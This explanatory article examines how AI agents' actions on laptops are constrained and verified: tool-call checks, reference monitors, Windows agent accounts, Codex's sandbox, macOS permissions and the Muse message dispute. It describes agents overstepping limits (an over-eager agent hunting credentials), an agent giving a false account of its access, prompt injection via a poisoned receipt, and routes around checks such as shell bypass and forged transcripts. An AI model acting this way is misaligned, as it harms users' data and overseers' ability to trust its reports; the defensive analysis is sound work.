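# Verifying what AI agents do on user devices, and what cannot be verified

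## What there is to verify when an agent acts on a user's device

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. On a laptop or phone, these tools can read and change files, run commands, open web pages and operate other applications, using access the device's owner has granted. Verifying such an agent means checking that it stayed within that access. Software makers try to do this by limiting what an agent can reach, blocking individual actions before they take effect and keeping records that people can read afterwards. A smaller body of research examines what an agent was trying to achieve. Much of the theory comes from computer security, where the problem of running untrusted programs is more than fifty years old.

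### From the model's choice to the disk

An agent consists of several pieces of software, often running on more than one computer. The model takes in text and produces text, and it often runs in a data centre. The harness is ordinary software on the user's machine that passes information to the model and executes the actions the model chooses. Tools are the operations the model can choose from, such as running a command or editing a file. The operating system controls the disk and the network, so any program must go through it to open a file.

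*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single action through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a note of the current folder, and sends it all to the model over HTTP. The model replies with either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do one thing. In Bolin's example, the call specifies the `shell` tool, the command `cat README.md` (which prints a file) and the folder to run it in. The call is only text, and nothing touches the disk until the harness executes it. The harness then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this process until the model produces a closing message.

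To execute the call, the harness starts a process that makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or write data. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the process's account has permission for each request, then carries it out or refuses it. A file changes when the kernel performs the write. The agent's closing message is more model output, so a report there that the file is ready isn't evidence about the file.

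A model that runs on the user's device can still have tools that read, change or execute things on it, as Shivam (2026) points out in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*. With a remote model, however, the contents of any file the agent reads go into the prompt and so leave the device for whoever runs the model. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, therefore treat reading a record and disclosing it to a hosted service as two decisions that need two permissions.

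The harness is the obvious place for a check, because every tool call passes through it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that allows each proposed call, denies it or asks the user. It first blocks a fixed class of dangerous operations and, in read-only mode, anything that isn't reading. It then checks the restrictions for the current run, the rules set by the user or the host application, and the presets of the chosen mode, in that order, and applies the first match. If no rule matches, the harness asks the user when the tool carries a confirmation flag and runs the call when it doesn't, so whoever set the flags decided what happens in cases the policy's author didn't anticipate.

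A check on tool calls can also miss an action that takes a different route. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks inside individual tools but none around the process as a whole. A write that the file tool refused went through when the agent used the shell. Conversely, Bolin writes that Codex confines its own shell tool but not tools that reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Those tools have to supply their own guardrails.

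### Zone and access level

Two settings describe what a user has allowed. The zone is the set of files, applications, sites and network addresses that the agent may touch. The access level is whether the agent may read, write, send or delete there. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, already showed this pairing as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a program), a column for each object (a file, a device or another program) and the permitted operations in each cell.

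Take a user who wants a year's receipts added up for a tax return. The agent may read the folder of receipts, may write only to a subfolder, and may send nothing over the network. Turned on its side, its row of the matrix looks like this:

| Object | Read | Write or send |
|---|---|---|
| `Receipts` | yes | no |
| `Receipts/Summary` | yes | yes |
| All other files | no | no |
| The network, apart from the agent's own model | no | no |

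The last line needs its exception because an agent that uses a remote model has to send data to it. A user who takes "sends nothing" literally will wrongly believe that the receipts stayed on the device.

Products tend to bundle zone and access level. Shivam reports that the Windows setup for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own PCs, has three profiles. Read-only lets the agent see the screen and device information. Standard adds running commands and editing files, and Full access adds the camera, location and control of the browser. Moving to Standard mostly raises the access level, while moving to Full access mostly widens the zone. Users can adjust individual capabilities, but none of the profiles, as Shivam describes them, limits the agent to one folder.

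### Containment, authorisation and aim

Zhou and Zhang note that completing a task does not prove that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. Even if the agent finishes and the total is correct, three questions remain, and each requires different evidence.

*Containment* means that the effects stayed inside the zone and within the permitted access level. A simple program can check this by representing each effect as a pair, an object and an operation, and looking the pair up in the matrix. The only hard part is getting a complete list of effects, including those of every process that the agent's commands started.

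The test for *authorisation* is whether the user's grant covered the effects. Zhou and Zhang define a grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority to the agent, under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. A tool's availability shows only what the agent can invoke. In the receipts example, permission to write to a folder commonly includes permission to delete its contents. The agent could delete last year's summary to tidy up, and every effect would pass the containment test, though the user never asked for this. The user also meant the grant for this tax return, so a background job that is still reading new receipts in March arguably falls outside the grant, even though it stays inside the zone. A lookup table can't decide such cases, because the evidence includes what the user said and meant.

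*Aim* is what the agent was trying to achieve, and the list of effects may not help to establish it. Suppose the agent is halfway through the receipts when it opens `Documents/bank-login.txt`, a file outside its zone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain this one.

- The agent made a mistake. It took the file for a bank receipt, or misjudged which folder it was in.
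- Someone hijacked it by prompt injection, which means text in a web page, file or message that makes an agent follow someone other than its user. One of the receipts, a PDF from an online shop, contains a line telling any assistant that reads it to fetch the bank details.
- It was over-eager. A receipt lacked an amount, and the agent went looking for a way into the account to find the figure.
- The model had an unwanted aim of its own, and collecting passwords served it.

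In all four cases the harness receives the same tool call and the kernel receives the same request to open the same file. Anthropic has logged a real over-eager case internally, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Simon Willison, who writes about software, distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection and worries more about prompt injection, where an adversary chooses the words. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see agents acting on an unwanted aim in practice, though it evaluates every model for this before release.

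Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That is right for the file in question, and it is a strong argument for working on containment first, because blocking an action doesn't require knowing why the agent attempted it. But the user also has to decide what to do next, and that depends on the cause. If the path was a mistake, the user needs to give a clearer instruction. If a poisoned receipt caused the action, the user needs to remove the receipt and check what else it triggered. If the model has an aim of its own, blocking one read doesn't remove that aim or stop the model from pursuing it through actions that break no rule.

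### The user's intent and the agent's intention

Several companies now sell checks on "intent", a word that covers two things. The user's intent is what the user wanted done, and one can compare an action with it. The agent's intention is the aim its action serves, and it shows in what the agent would do in other circumstances.

Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* has a clear example of checking authorisation. A user makes a request about `sales-report.pdf`. When the agent tries to read the file, one component compares the action with the original request, then a policy engine checks whether this agent may do this to this file, and both checks pass. When the agent tries to delete the file, the comparison fails, even though the user personally has the right to delete it. The separate policy check is there to catch cases such as reading another team's private report, which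 could appear to match a request to "read a report". *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a research system that goes further and converts the request into a short-lived "intent certificate", which narrows the set of available tools and serves as the standard for each proposed effect. These checks are valuable because they make authorisation precise enough for a program, but they don't verify the agent's aim.

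Vendors' descriptions are looser, but by their own accounts their products also measure an agent against a purpose that people assigned to it. Lasso Security's Intent Deputy checks whether an action is "aligned with the agent's authorized purpose", according to its product chief in Help Net Security's *Lasso's Intent Deputy secures AI agents through real-time behavioral intent analysis* (2026). It also compares the agent with its own past behaviour. BigID (2026) advertises "Intent-Based Activity Monitoring", which establishes what an agent is supposed to be doing and flags departures. Token Security starts from the premise that two agents with identical permissions can behave very differently depending on what each is trying to accomplish. But its remedy, as described in Help Net Security's *Token Security advances AI agent protection with intent-based controls* (2026), is to work out what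 agents "are designed and scoped to do" and cut their permissions to fit. Microsoft's researchers use the term "intent" more carefully. The title of Copty, Haiby and Hen's *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (2026) lists user, developer, role and organisational intent, all of which belong to people.

Comparing the record of a run with the user's request cannot show what the agent intended. Suppose two agents each read two hundred receipts, write one correct total and stop, but one of them would have uploaded the receipts if the network had been open. Their records are identical, so any check that uses only the record and the request gives the same result for both. To tell the agents apart, someone has to change the circumstances and watch what they do, or find evidence in their written reasoning or inside the model.

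### Before, during and after the action

Checks also differ in when they happen. Some block an action before it takes effect, either by making it impossible or by stopping it at the point of execution. The least selective form is a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system refuses a program anything outside set limits. A more selective form checks each request individually. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a system for coding agents that intercepts each system call and evaluates it before the kernel runs it, so a denied operation never takes effect and harmless parts of the same command can go ahead.

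Runtime monitoring means observing the agent while it works. If the monitor can also stop the agent, it is partly enforcement. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes this cycle. Let $s_k$ be the state of everything the policy depends on, and $t_k$ the tool call the agent proposes. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would result, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$. If the policy rejects that state, the monitor blocks the call, keeps $s_{k+1} = s_k$ and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and $s_{k+1} = s'_{k+1}$. Tracking state lets the policy block a call that is harmless alone but harmful after another. For example, if the state records that the agent has opened a receipt, the policy can forbid sending from then on. The method depends on $\Delta$ being accurate, but it is hard to predict what an arbitrary shell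 command will do.

According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that can only release or refuse an action is also limited because it must decide at once, from the record so far, while the action's legitimacy often depends on an intent that nobody could specify in advance. Such a monitor will tend either to refuse legitimate work or to release attacks. *Kairos* proposes holding the effect in a staging area and validating it before it becomes final, which suits a file edit. A monitor that can only observe is weaker still. It can detect that a file has been deleted or a message sent, but of the two, only the file might be restored from a backup. Stop commands can also fail. Li and colleagues found that a task's identifier could refer to a wrapper around a process, so the agent reported a stop while the process kept running.

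With logging, people judge an agent's actions after they happen. Jin and colleagues require every executed tool call to leave a permission decision, a start event and an end event, in that order. This helps reconstruct who allowed what, but the rule applies to each tool call, so one shell command that opens forty files needs only three entries. Logs are also less reliable when the agent writes them itself, as in the three programs that Li and colleagues examined. All three accepted a forged transcript entry as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. A tamper-evident log reveals later changes and deletions, but not events that were never recorded. Even a complete, accurate log covers only what the agent did, and Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to look as well at the unauthorised effects that remained possible.

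### The reference monitor

Anderson's report supplies the standard for judging any of these mechanisms. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some user would write programs to attack it. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user or program may do. A reference monitor must meet three requirements.

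1. It must be tamper-proof. If the program under control can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and then has to meet the other two requirements itself.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that the check works in every case.

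Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. The Honeywell 635, a computer of the time, confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended the confinement while the operating system acted on a program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would solve that problem, but the system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

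Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in an agent's prompt ("never open files outside this folder") satisfy none of the three requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims that a checkpoint running in a separate process between the agent and its MCP tools satisfies all three, provided there is no other path to the tools. An agent with an unrestricted shell would break that condition. AgentBouncer checks system calls, so a shell command can't bypass it as easily. But a system call reveals little about its purpose, and when a request falls outside its fixed profile, AgentBouncer asks a language model to weigh necessity and safety. Nobody can yet analyse a language model completely, so this part of the design gives up the third requirement in exchange for better judgement.

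Passing tests does not make up for a missing requirement. The Air Force had used "tiger teams" to try to break into its systems. No team was known to have failed, but Anderson observed that if one failed to break in, this would show only that the system's security was unknown. Likewise, an agent's security is still unknown after it resists a batch of prompt injections.

Anderson's scheme also requires the system to identify which subject is making a request. In the receipts example, the user may open every file on the device but the agent may open only a few, so they need separate rows in the matrix. Li and colleagues found that agents by default run with the full authority of the user who started them. Ordinary file permissions then have one row for both, so the kernel allows the agent's request to read `bank-login.txt` because the user's account may read it.

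## Agent accounts and sandboxes on Windows

The obvious fix is to give the agent its own account, and so its own row in Anderson's matrix. Windows decides most file requests by account. Every process runs under an account, and every file and folder has an access control list (ACL) that names the accounts and groups that may read, change or run it. An ACL is one column of the matrix, stored with the object. Once the agent and the user have different accounts, ordinary ACL entries can give them different access, and the kernel enforces those entries just as it keeps two people who share a PC out of each other's files.

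Microsoft built its design for agents around a separate account. OpenAI first tried to build its Codex sandbox without separate accounts, and added them only because it found no other way to block network access.

### An account for the agent

Microsoft announced its design in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) on 16 October, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that works on local files by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. When the user switches the feature on, Windows creates a standard account, without administrator rights, for the agent. The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in theirs. Applications the agent opens there also run under the agent's account.

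Windows treats the agent much like a second person using the PC. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), Microsoft's support page for the feature, lists a known issue in which a user who shuts down the PC while Copilot Actions is running may see a warning that someone else is still using the PC.

The agent's separate account makes it possible to distinguish its actions from the user's. Suppose a file in `Receipts` disappears and Windows has a record of the deletion. The record shows which account deleted the file, so it can't show whether the agent or the user did it if they share an account. Microsoft's stated goal is for all of an agent's actions to be distinguishable from the user's, and one of its principles is to support this with a tamper-evident log.

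Attributing an action to an account requires a record of the action. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records system events for threat detection, is now part of Windows but is off by default, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる？* (2026). Even when there is a record, the account only identifies who acted and doesn't explain why.

The account also lets the user grant access to the agent alone. Microsoft compares this to sharing files with family members or coworkers who have accounts on the same device, and says the user can revoke access at any time. Each agent has its own account and permissions, so granting one agent access to a folder does not grant it to another.

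### Six folders at a time

By default, Windows users cannot read each other's profile directories, where Windows keeps a person's documents and settings. A new agent account can therefore initially access almost none of the user's files. However, an agent in the workspace can request access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders, and Windows then grants it read and write access.

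In the first preview, turning on the feature gave agents access to all six folders, and the only way to revoke that access was to turn the feature off. Since preview build 26100.7344, which Microsoft documented in December 2025, Windows asks the user for consent when an agent requests access to the folders. Each agent has a settings page where the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. As Microsoft describes them, these choices apply to the six folders as a group. The agent can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open, and use any application installed for all users.

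If `Receipts` is inside Documents, a single "yes" lets the agent read and change the receipts, and also gives it access to `bank-login.txt`. The operating system enforces a boundary, but that boundary allows far more access than the task needs. A careful user could refuse access to the six folders and share only `Receipts` with the agent's account, read-only, with write access to `Summary`. Microsoft says sharing with an agent works like sharing with another person, so this should come close to the matrix in the previous section, but the user would have to set the permissions by hand. Neither of Microsoft's 2025 descriptions mentions a limit on the account's network access.

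### From a preview to Execution Containers

Microsoft began gradually rolling out the agent workspace in November 2025 to Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows. According to the December version of the support page, the feature was still experimental and off by default. Only an administrator can enable it, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the device. Mynavi News didn't include the agent workspace in its October 2026 list of the main features of that year's Windows 11 update, version 26H2. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft also adds features to Windows between annual updates, but there is no clear sign that the workspace in its original form ever left preview.

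The idea became a finished product on 7 October 2026, when Microsoft made Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) generally available. A developer writes a policy listing the files and network destinations that a task needs, and Windows enforces it from outside the agent, so the agent cannot grant itself more access. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* presents MXC as the successor to the workspace and describes four kinds of container. The session container is the most similar to the workspace, with its own account, desktop and clipboard. A process container is lighter and confines a program within the user's own environment. A third kind runs Linux tools, and an experimental fourth uses a small virtual machine.

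MXC policies can be more specific than a choice about access to six folders. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the release, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The policy lets the agent read and write the site's code and read the production server's configuration, but not change that configuration, even if the model selects that change as the quickest way to finish.

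To write such a policy, a developer has to know what the agent will need. MXC therefore has three modes, according to Clubic. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records each refused attempt. Permissive mode records those operations but lets them through, so a developer can see what a policy would break before imposing it. The records would help anyone checking an agent's conduct, since they show what it tried to do as well as what it did. However, they exist only for process containers on Windows.

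How far users can rely on the boundary is less clear. In 2025 Microsoft promised to apply its usual standards for security fixes to the boundaries under the agent workspace. In June 2026, when MXC was an early preview, its public code repository carried a notice that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft recasts Windows as a platform* (2026). Attribution is also incomplete. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described session containers in which Windows attributes every action to the agent's own identity. But the controls that would let a company separate its employees' activity from their agents' were not yet available when MXC was released, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026).

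### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox

OpenAI needed a Windows sandbox for Codex before any of this was ready. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how Wiesen's team built one. When he joined OpenAI in September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let Codex run everything unchecked. OpenAI wanted the default that Codex already had on other systems, where the agent may read almost anywhere, may write only in its workspace (here, the folder in which the user starts Codex), and has no internet access unless the user allows it.

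The team considered three existing Windows tools and rejected them all.

- AppContainer gives an application access only to the resources it declares. That suits an app whose needs are known in advance. Codex runs command shells, Git (which tracks versions of code), Python, build tools and any other program the model picks.
- Windows Sandbox starts a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. This isolates programs well, but Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's real tools. Windows Home doesn't include it either.
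- Mandatory Integrity Control labels processes and files with levels of trust, and stops a process from writing to anything above its own level. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and labelled the workspace low to match. But then every other low-trust process on the machine could have written to the user's project too.

MXC has since returned to the first of these. Its process container uses mechanisms based on AppContainer, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. The learning and permissive modes partly answer OpenAI's objection, because a developer can run a program to find out what access it needs. They help less with an agent that may later choose a different tool. Clubic and Exame list Codex among the agents that work with MXC, though neither reports that OpenAI has retired its own sandbox.

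### What happens when a command tries to write

The Codex sandbox depends on two Windows features. The first is the security identifier, or SID, which Windows uses to identify an account or group in an ACL. Software can also create a SID that belongs to no user. OpenAI's setup program creates one called `sandbox-write` and gives it permission to write, execute and delete in the workspace and any extra folders the user has configured.

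The other feature is the write-restricted token. Windows attaches a token to each process to record whose authority the process has. A write-restricted token also contains a list of SIDs that Windows checks whenever the process tries to write. For Codex, the list contains the SIDs for `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, the group that covers all ordinary accounts.

Suppose the user starts Codex in `Receipts/Summary`, and the model asks for a command that saves the total in `total.csv`.

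1. The harness, `codex.exe`, receives the tool call. It runs under the user's own account, and starts a small helper program under a separate sandbox account.
2. The helper makes a write-restricted token for that account and launches the command with it.
3. The command asks Windows to write the file. Windows makes the ordinary permission check: may this account write here?
4. Windows also checks the restricted list: may at least one SID on the list write here?
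5. If both answers are yes, the write goes ahead. If either is no, Windows refuses it.

In symbols, let $W(x, o)$ mean that the ACL of object $o$ lets identity $x$ write to it. A command that runs under account $u$ with restricted list $R$ can write to $o$ only if

$$W(u, o) \;\wedge\; \exists\, s \in R : W(s, o).$$

The list can therefore only take permissions away. `sandbox-write` has permission in `Summary`, so the second condition holds there. If the command tries to overwrite a spreadsheet elsewhere in Documents, Windows normally refuses, whatever the reason for the attempt. Even if the account could write there, nothing on the list normally can.

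The setup program also explicitly denies `sandbox-write` permission to change three folders inside the workspace: `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. The `.git` folder contains the project's version history. Wiesen doesn't explain why these folders are protected, but the names `.codex` and `.agents` suggest settings for Codex and other agents, and an agent that could rewrite its own settings might loosen its own limits.

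Child processes also inherit the limits. If the command is a Python script that starts a second program, which starts a third, all three run under the same limits. This inheritance is the main advantage of enforcement by the operating system, because nobody has to predict what a command will do. But the limits apply only to what the harness launches in the sandbox. `codex.exe` itself still runs as the user, so Wiesen's design does not close the gap that Li and colleagues found around the agent's process as a whole.

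### Cutting off the network

OpenAI's first prototype ran commands under the user's account and needed no administrator rights. It could restrict writes in the way just described, but it restricted network access only weakly. It set environment variables that many programs read at startup, so that their traffic went to a dead address. It also put dummy versions of some network tools ahead of the real ones in the search path. Neither measure stopped a program that ignored these settings and opened its own connection. Wiesen points out that plenty of harmless software does this, so traffic could get through even when nobody was attacking the system.

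Windows Firewall can block network access, but the team could not limit the block to Codex and the processes it starts. A firewall rule can't refer to a SID on a token's restricted list. A rule against `codex.exe` would miss the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, while a rule against Python would also block the user's own scripts. A rule against the user's account would block the user's other programs too.

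The remaining option was to run the commands under another account. The current design creates two, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and the firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the first. The restricted token still controls writes under both accounts. As a result of the new design, setup now needs administrator permission.

The firewall does not block the harness, because Codex has to reach its model, so the harness still sends OpenAI whatever a command prints. The firewall prevents a command from sending the user's bank details to a stranger's server, but if a command prints them, they still leave the device.

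Some Codex installations lack the firewall rule. In *The Windows Sandbox Deep Dive*, an independent blog post, Vaughan reports that Codex falls back to the weaker design on machines where company policy forbids new accounts or administrator access. Users who rely on the network being off therefore need to know which mode is active. According to Vaughan, the command `codex doctor` shows the state of the accounts, firewall rules and ACLs, and administrators can forbid the fallback.

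### The same job on macOS and Linux

On other operating systems, OpenAI could start from tools that already confine a process and its descendants. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which takes a file of rules when a program starts, so Codex can write a new file for each situation. On Windows, the limits are stored in the access control lists (ACLs) of real folders, so changing them can be slow, and the entries stay on the user's disk.

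For Linux, Wiesen mentions seccomp, which filters the system calls a process may make, and bubblewrap, which can start a program with only selected folders visible. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) lists seccomp together with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files. It also describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which runs the whole agent inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, with a list of permitted network addresses. The Codex sandbox on Windows instead confines the commands and leaves the harness outside.

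### What the operating system guarantees

The receipts example shows how the two Windows designs differ. The table assumes that `Receipts` is inside Documents, that the user has given the agent account access to the six folders, and that Codex starts in `Summary` with network access turned off.

| Effect | Wanted | Agent account | Codex sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `Receipts` | yes | allowed | allowed |
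| Write to `Receipts/Summary` | yes | allowed | allowed |
| Change other files in `Receipts` | no | allowed | refused |
| Read `Documents/bank-login.txt` | no | allowed | allowed |
| Read the rest of the user's profile | no | refused by default | mostly allowed |
| Send data from a command over the network | no | no limit described | refused |

Codex restricts writing and network access more tightly than the agent account does, but the agent account is stricter about reading outside the six folders. Neither stops an agent from reading `bank-login.txt`, the example from the previous section.

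The Codex sandbox guarantees that a sandboxed command and its descendants can change files only where both permission checks pass, and that they cannot open outbound connections under the offline account. This guarantee holds whatever the model's instructions or objective, but it depends on several assumptions.

- Windows applies tokens, ACLs and firewall rules correctly. Nobody can confirm this completely, since Windows is far larger than the systems that Anderson already considered too big to analyse.
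- The ACLs already on the machine are sensible. Everyone is on the restricted list, so a folder that lets Everyone write can pass both checks even if it is outside the workspace. Vaughan describes this gap only for the fallback mode, but Wiesen gives the same list for the current design.
- OpenAI's own programs work as intended. They choose the account, build the token and set the permissions, and they do so from outside the sandbox.
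- The action actually goes through the sandbox. Codex has a full access mode without restrictions, and, as Bolin notes, its sandbox doesn't cover tools that it reaches through MCP.

Wiesen's post explains the design but reports no tests of it against an attacker. Confidence in the guarantee therefore rests on the reasoning above and on the track record of the underlying Windows mechanisms, which are much older than AI agents.

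### Wide reading and damage inside the workspace

OpenAI deliberately chose broad read access. By default, the separate sandbox accounts would have had no access to the user's profile, like Microsoft's agent account. But coding tools look for settings and components across the disk, and Wiesen writes that even simple reads would often have failed. The setup program therefore gives the sandbox accounts permission to read the user's profile and the Windows and program folders. The restricted list doesn't block these reads, because Windows checks it only for writes.

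The sandbox would have done little to stop Anthropic's over-eager agent from searching configuration files for credentials. It might have stopped a command from using the credentials online, but not from finding them. Vaughan reports in *Codex Computer Use on Windows* that newer versions of Codex can also enforce rules against reading particular files. Wiesen's post doesn't mention such rules, and they would protect only the files that somebody thought to list.

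The sandbox does not prevent the agent from doing harm inside the workspace. `sandbox-write` has permission to delete, so the unrequested deletion of last year's summary would pass both checks. The agent can also save a wrong total over a correct one, or break a program it was supposed to repair. A smaller workspace limits how much the agent can damage, but the agent still needs write access to the files the user wants changed, which are often the most important ones. To catch a bad edit, someone has to compare it with the request, and backups help only if the agent can't change or delete them.

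### Control of the screen and mouse

Since 29 May 2026, according to Vaughan, Codex on Windows has also been able to take screenshots, move the mouse and type into any visible application. These actions can have effects outside the command sandbox. For example, if Codex clicks "Delete" in the user's photo program, it is the photo program that sends the delete request to Windows. The user started that program, and it runs under the user's account without a restricted token, so Windows would normally allow the deletion. The sandbox still applies to any shell command Codex runs during the same task.

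For clicks and typing, Codex relies on the user's approval instead. Vaughan reports that the agent must present each action before carrying it out, and he warns that people may start approving long series of prompts without reading them. Blocking a write works even when nobody is watching, but approval protects users only as far as they understand what a click will do. For example, a button labelled "Sync" may move many files.

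Microsoft's agent workspace handles this case better. The agent clicks on its own desktop, in applications that run under its own account, so the ACLs also apply to those applications' file requests. A photo program there can delete only pictures that the agent's account may delete, but that includes everything in Pictures if the user has agreed to give the agent access to the six folders.

The account's restrictions also do not extend beyond the device. If the user signs in to a webmail service in the agent's browser, the mail server receives requests from the user's mail account and cannot detect which Windows account they came from. The ACLs on the PC do not restrict which messages the agent can read, send or delete there.

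## Meta's Muse and the private messages: permissions and logs on the Mac

A Mac app normally runs under the account of the user who opened it, so account permissions alone would let an agent open whatever its user can. macOS therefore keeps separate permissions for each app, so each app has its own row in the access matrix without needing its own account. In September 2026 a journalist and Meta disagreed about what Meta's agent, Muse, had been allowed to read on one Mac, and their dispute is a good test of what a Mac's records can prove.

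### Permissions that belong to an app

Apple manages these permissions through a system called Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC). macOS has enforced TCC for files since version 10.15, according to Apple's platform security guide. The rules apply to apps, command-line tools and other processes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). Protected folders include Desktop, Documents, Downloads and those on removable storage.

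A request to open a protected file has to pass two checks. Let $P(u, o)$ mean that account $u$ may open file $o$, and $T(a, o)$ that TCC lets app $a$ open it. The request succeeds only if

$$P(u, o) \;\wedge\; T(a, o).$$

Full Disk Access is a single switch that makes $T(a, o)$ true for nearly every file, including Mail, Messages and Safari data, without changing $P(u, o)$. Apple created it for programs such as backup software, which have to copy everything. Shivam reports that an app can't turn it on through its own code, so the user has to do it in System Settings. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* warns that the app can then read, change, delete and export the data without asking.

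When an app has trouble accessing individual folders, the simplest fix is usually to give it Full Disk Access, though the Eclectic Light Company notes that this can leave many apps with access they don't need. Makers of desktop agents such as OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant it too, according to Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*, because an agent that can read everything can do more kinds of tasks.

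### Aten's claim and Meta's reply

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with apps for the Mac and the iPhone, on 8 September 2026. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that Jason Aten, a technology columnist at Inc., claimed on 19 September that Muse was reading his private messages.

According to Aten's account in Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, he had installed Muse on his iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. In the Messages app, he and a podcast co-host discussed the new iPhone 18 Pro and his decision to keep last year's model. Muse then suggested the topic would make a good article and offered to research it.

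Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the context to the iPhone app. It said it wasn't reading the messages themselves and had no access to his chat history. Aten looked further and found that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had never given Muse Full Disk Access.

Meta denied that this could have happened without his consent. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said that the Messages connection is optional and that Muse can't read message content unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that David Singleton, another Meta executive, described several permission steps and said that even a bug in the app could not bypass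 them. He also said that Muse's explanation to Aten, which mentioned notifications, was inaccurate.

The two sides do agree that nobody should rely on Muse's statements about itself. Its explanation was model output, like any agent's closing message, and the model could generate it without checking a record.

### What an outside test could show

Manton Reece, who develops the Mac app Micro.blog, tried to reproduce the access. Like Muse, his app runs outside Apple's app sandbox. Reece (2026) reports in *Muse privacy and trust* that he added code to read the Messages database on his own Mac, and macOS blocked the attempt because his app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried to have his app read the database through Terminal, which often has Full Disk Access. macOS showed a prompt asking him to confirm that his app could control Terminal. Reece thinks Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

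This is good evidence for half of Meta's reply. An ordinary app can't read the database without Full Disk Access, so that permission was probably on at some point. But the connector is a switch inside Muse. Once Full Disk Access is on, macOS will let Muse open the database even if the connector is off, and only Meta's code prevents it from doing so. Only Meta's code enforces the read-only option too, because Full Disk Access includes permission to change and delete data. Singleton's assurance about bugs therefore holds for the part that macOS enforces, but doesn't cover a bug in the connector.

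macOS can have bugs as well. Tsai, in *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple*, quotes a 2023 report that apps could still read the Mail folder after the user had revoked Full Disk Access. Apple closed the case, stating that it had not been able to identify a security issue. Michael Tsai, who develops Mac software and blogs about it, also still hears from customers who add an app to the Full Disk Access list and then can't find it there, as he writes in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026). Neither problem explains how an app could read Messages if it had never had the permission. But someone who had granted access and later withdrawn it might honestly find the switch off while the app carried on reading. Nothing published shows that this happened to Aten.

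Aten's evidence is also incomplete, because Tom's Hardware doesn't explain where he saw the row number. If it was in a log file or on a progress screen, it is strong evidence that Muse read the database. If it came from Muse's replies, it could be as unreliable as the story about notifications.

The press has reported no resolution. In November, Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* repeated both versions without determining which was correct. Reece had already observed that it was very hard to work out afterward what went wrong. His test could show what macOS does but not the state of Aten's Mac in September.

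### Permission, reading and understanding

Aten and Meta were partly arguing about different facts. Meta argued that Aten must have granted permission. Aten argued that Muse had read his messages and that he had not knowingly agreed to it. Checking each of these three claims would require a separate record.

| Fact to establish | What macOS keeps | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| The user granted permission | The current setting, with gaps | The user, in System Settings |
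| The app read the data | No lasting list of files read, by default | Security software that was already recording; the app's maker, if it keeps a log |
| The user understood the grant | Nothing | Nobody |

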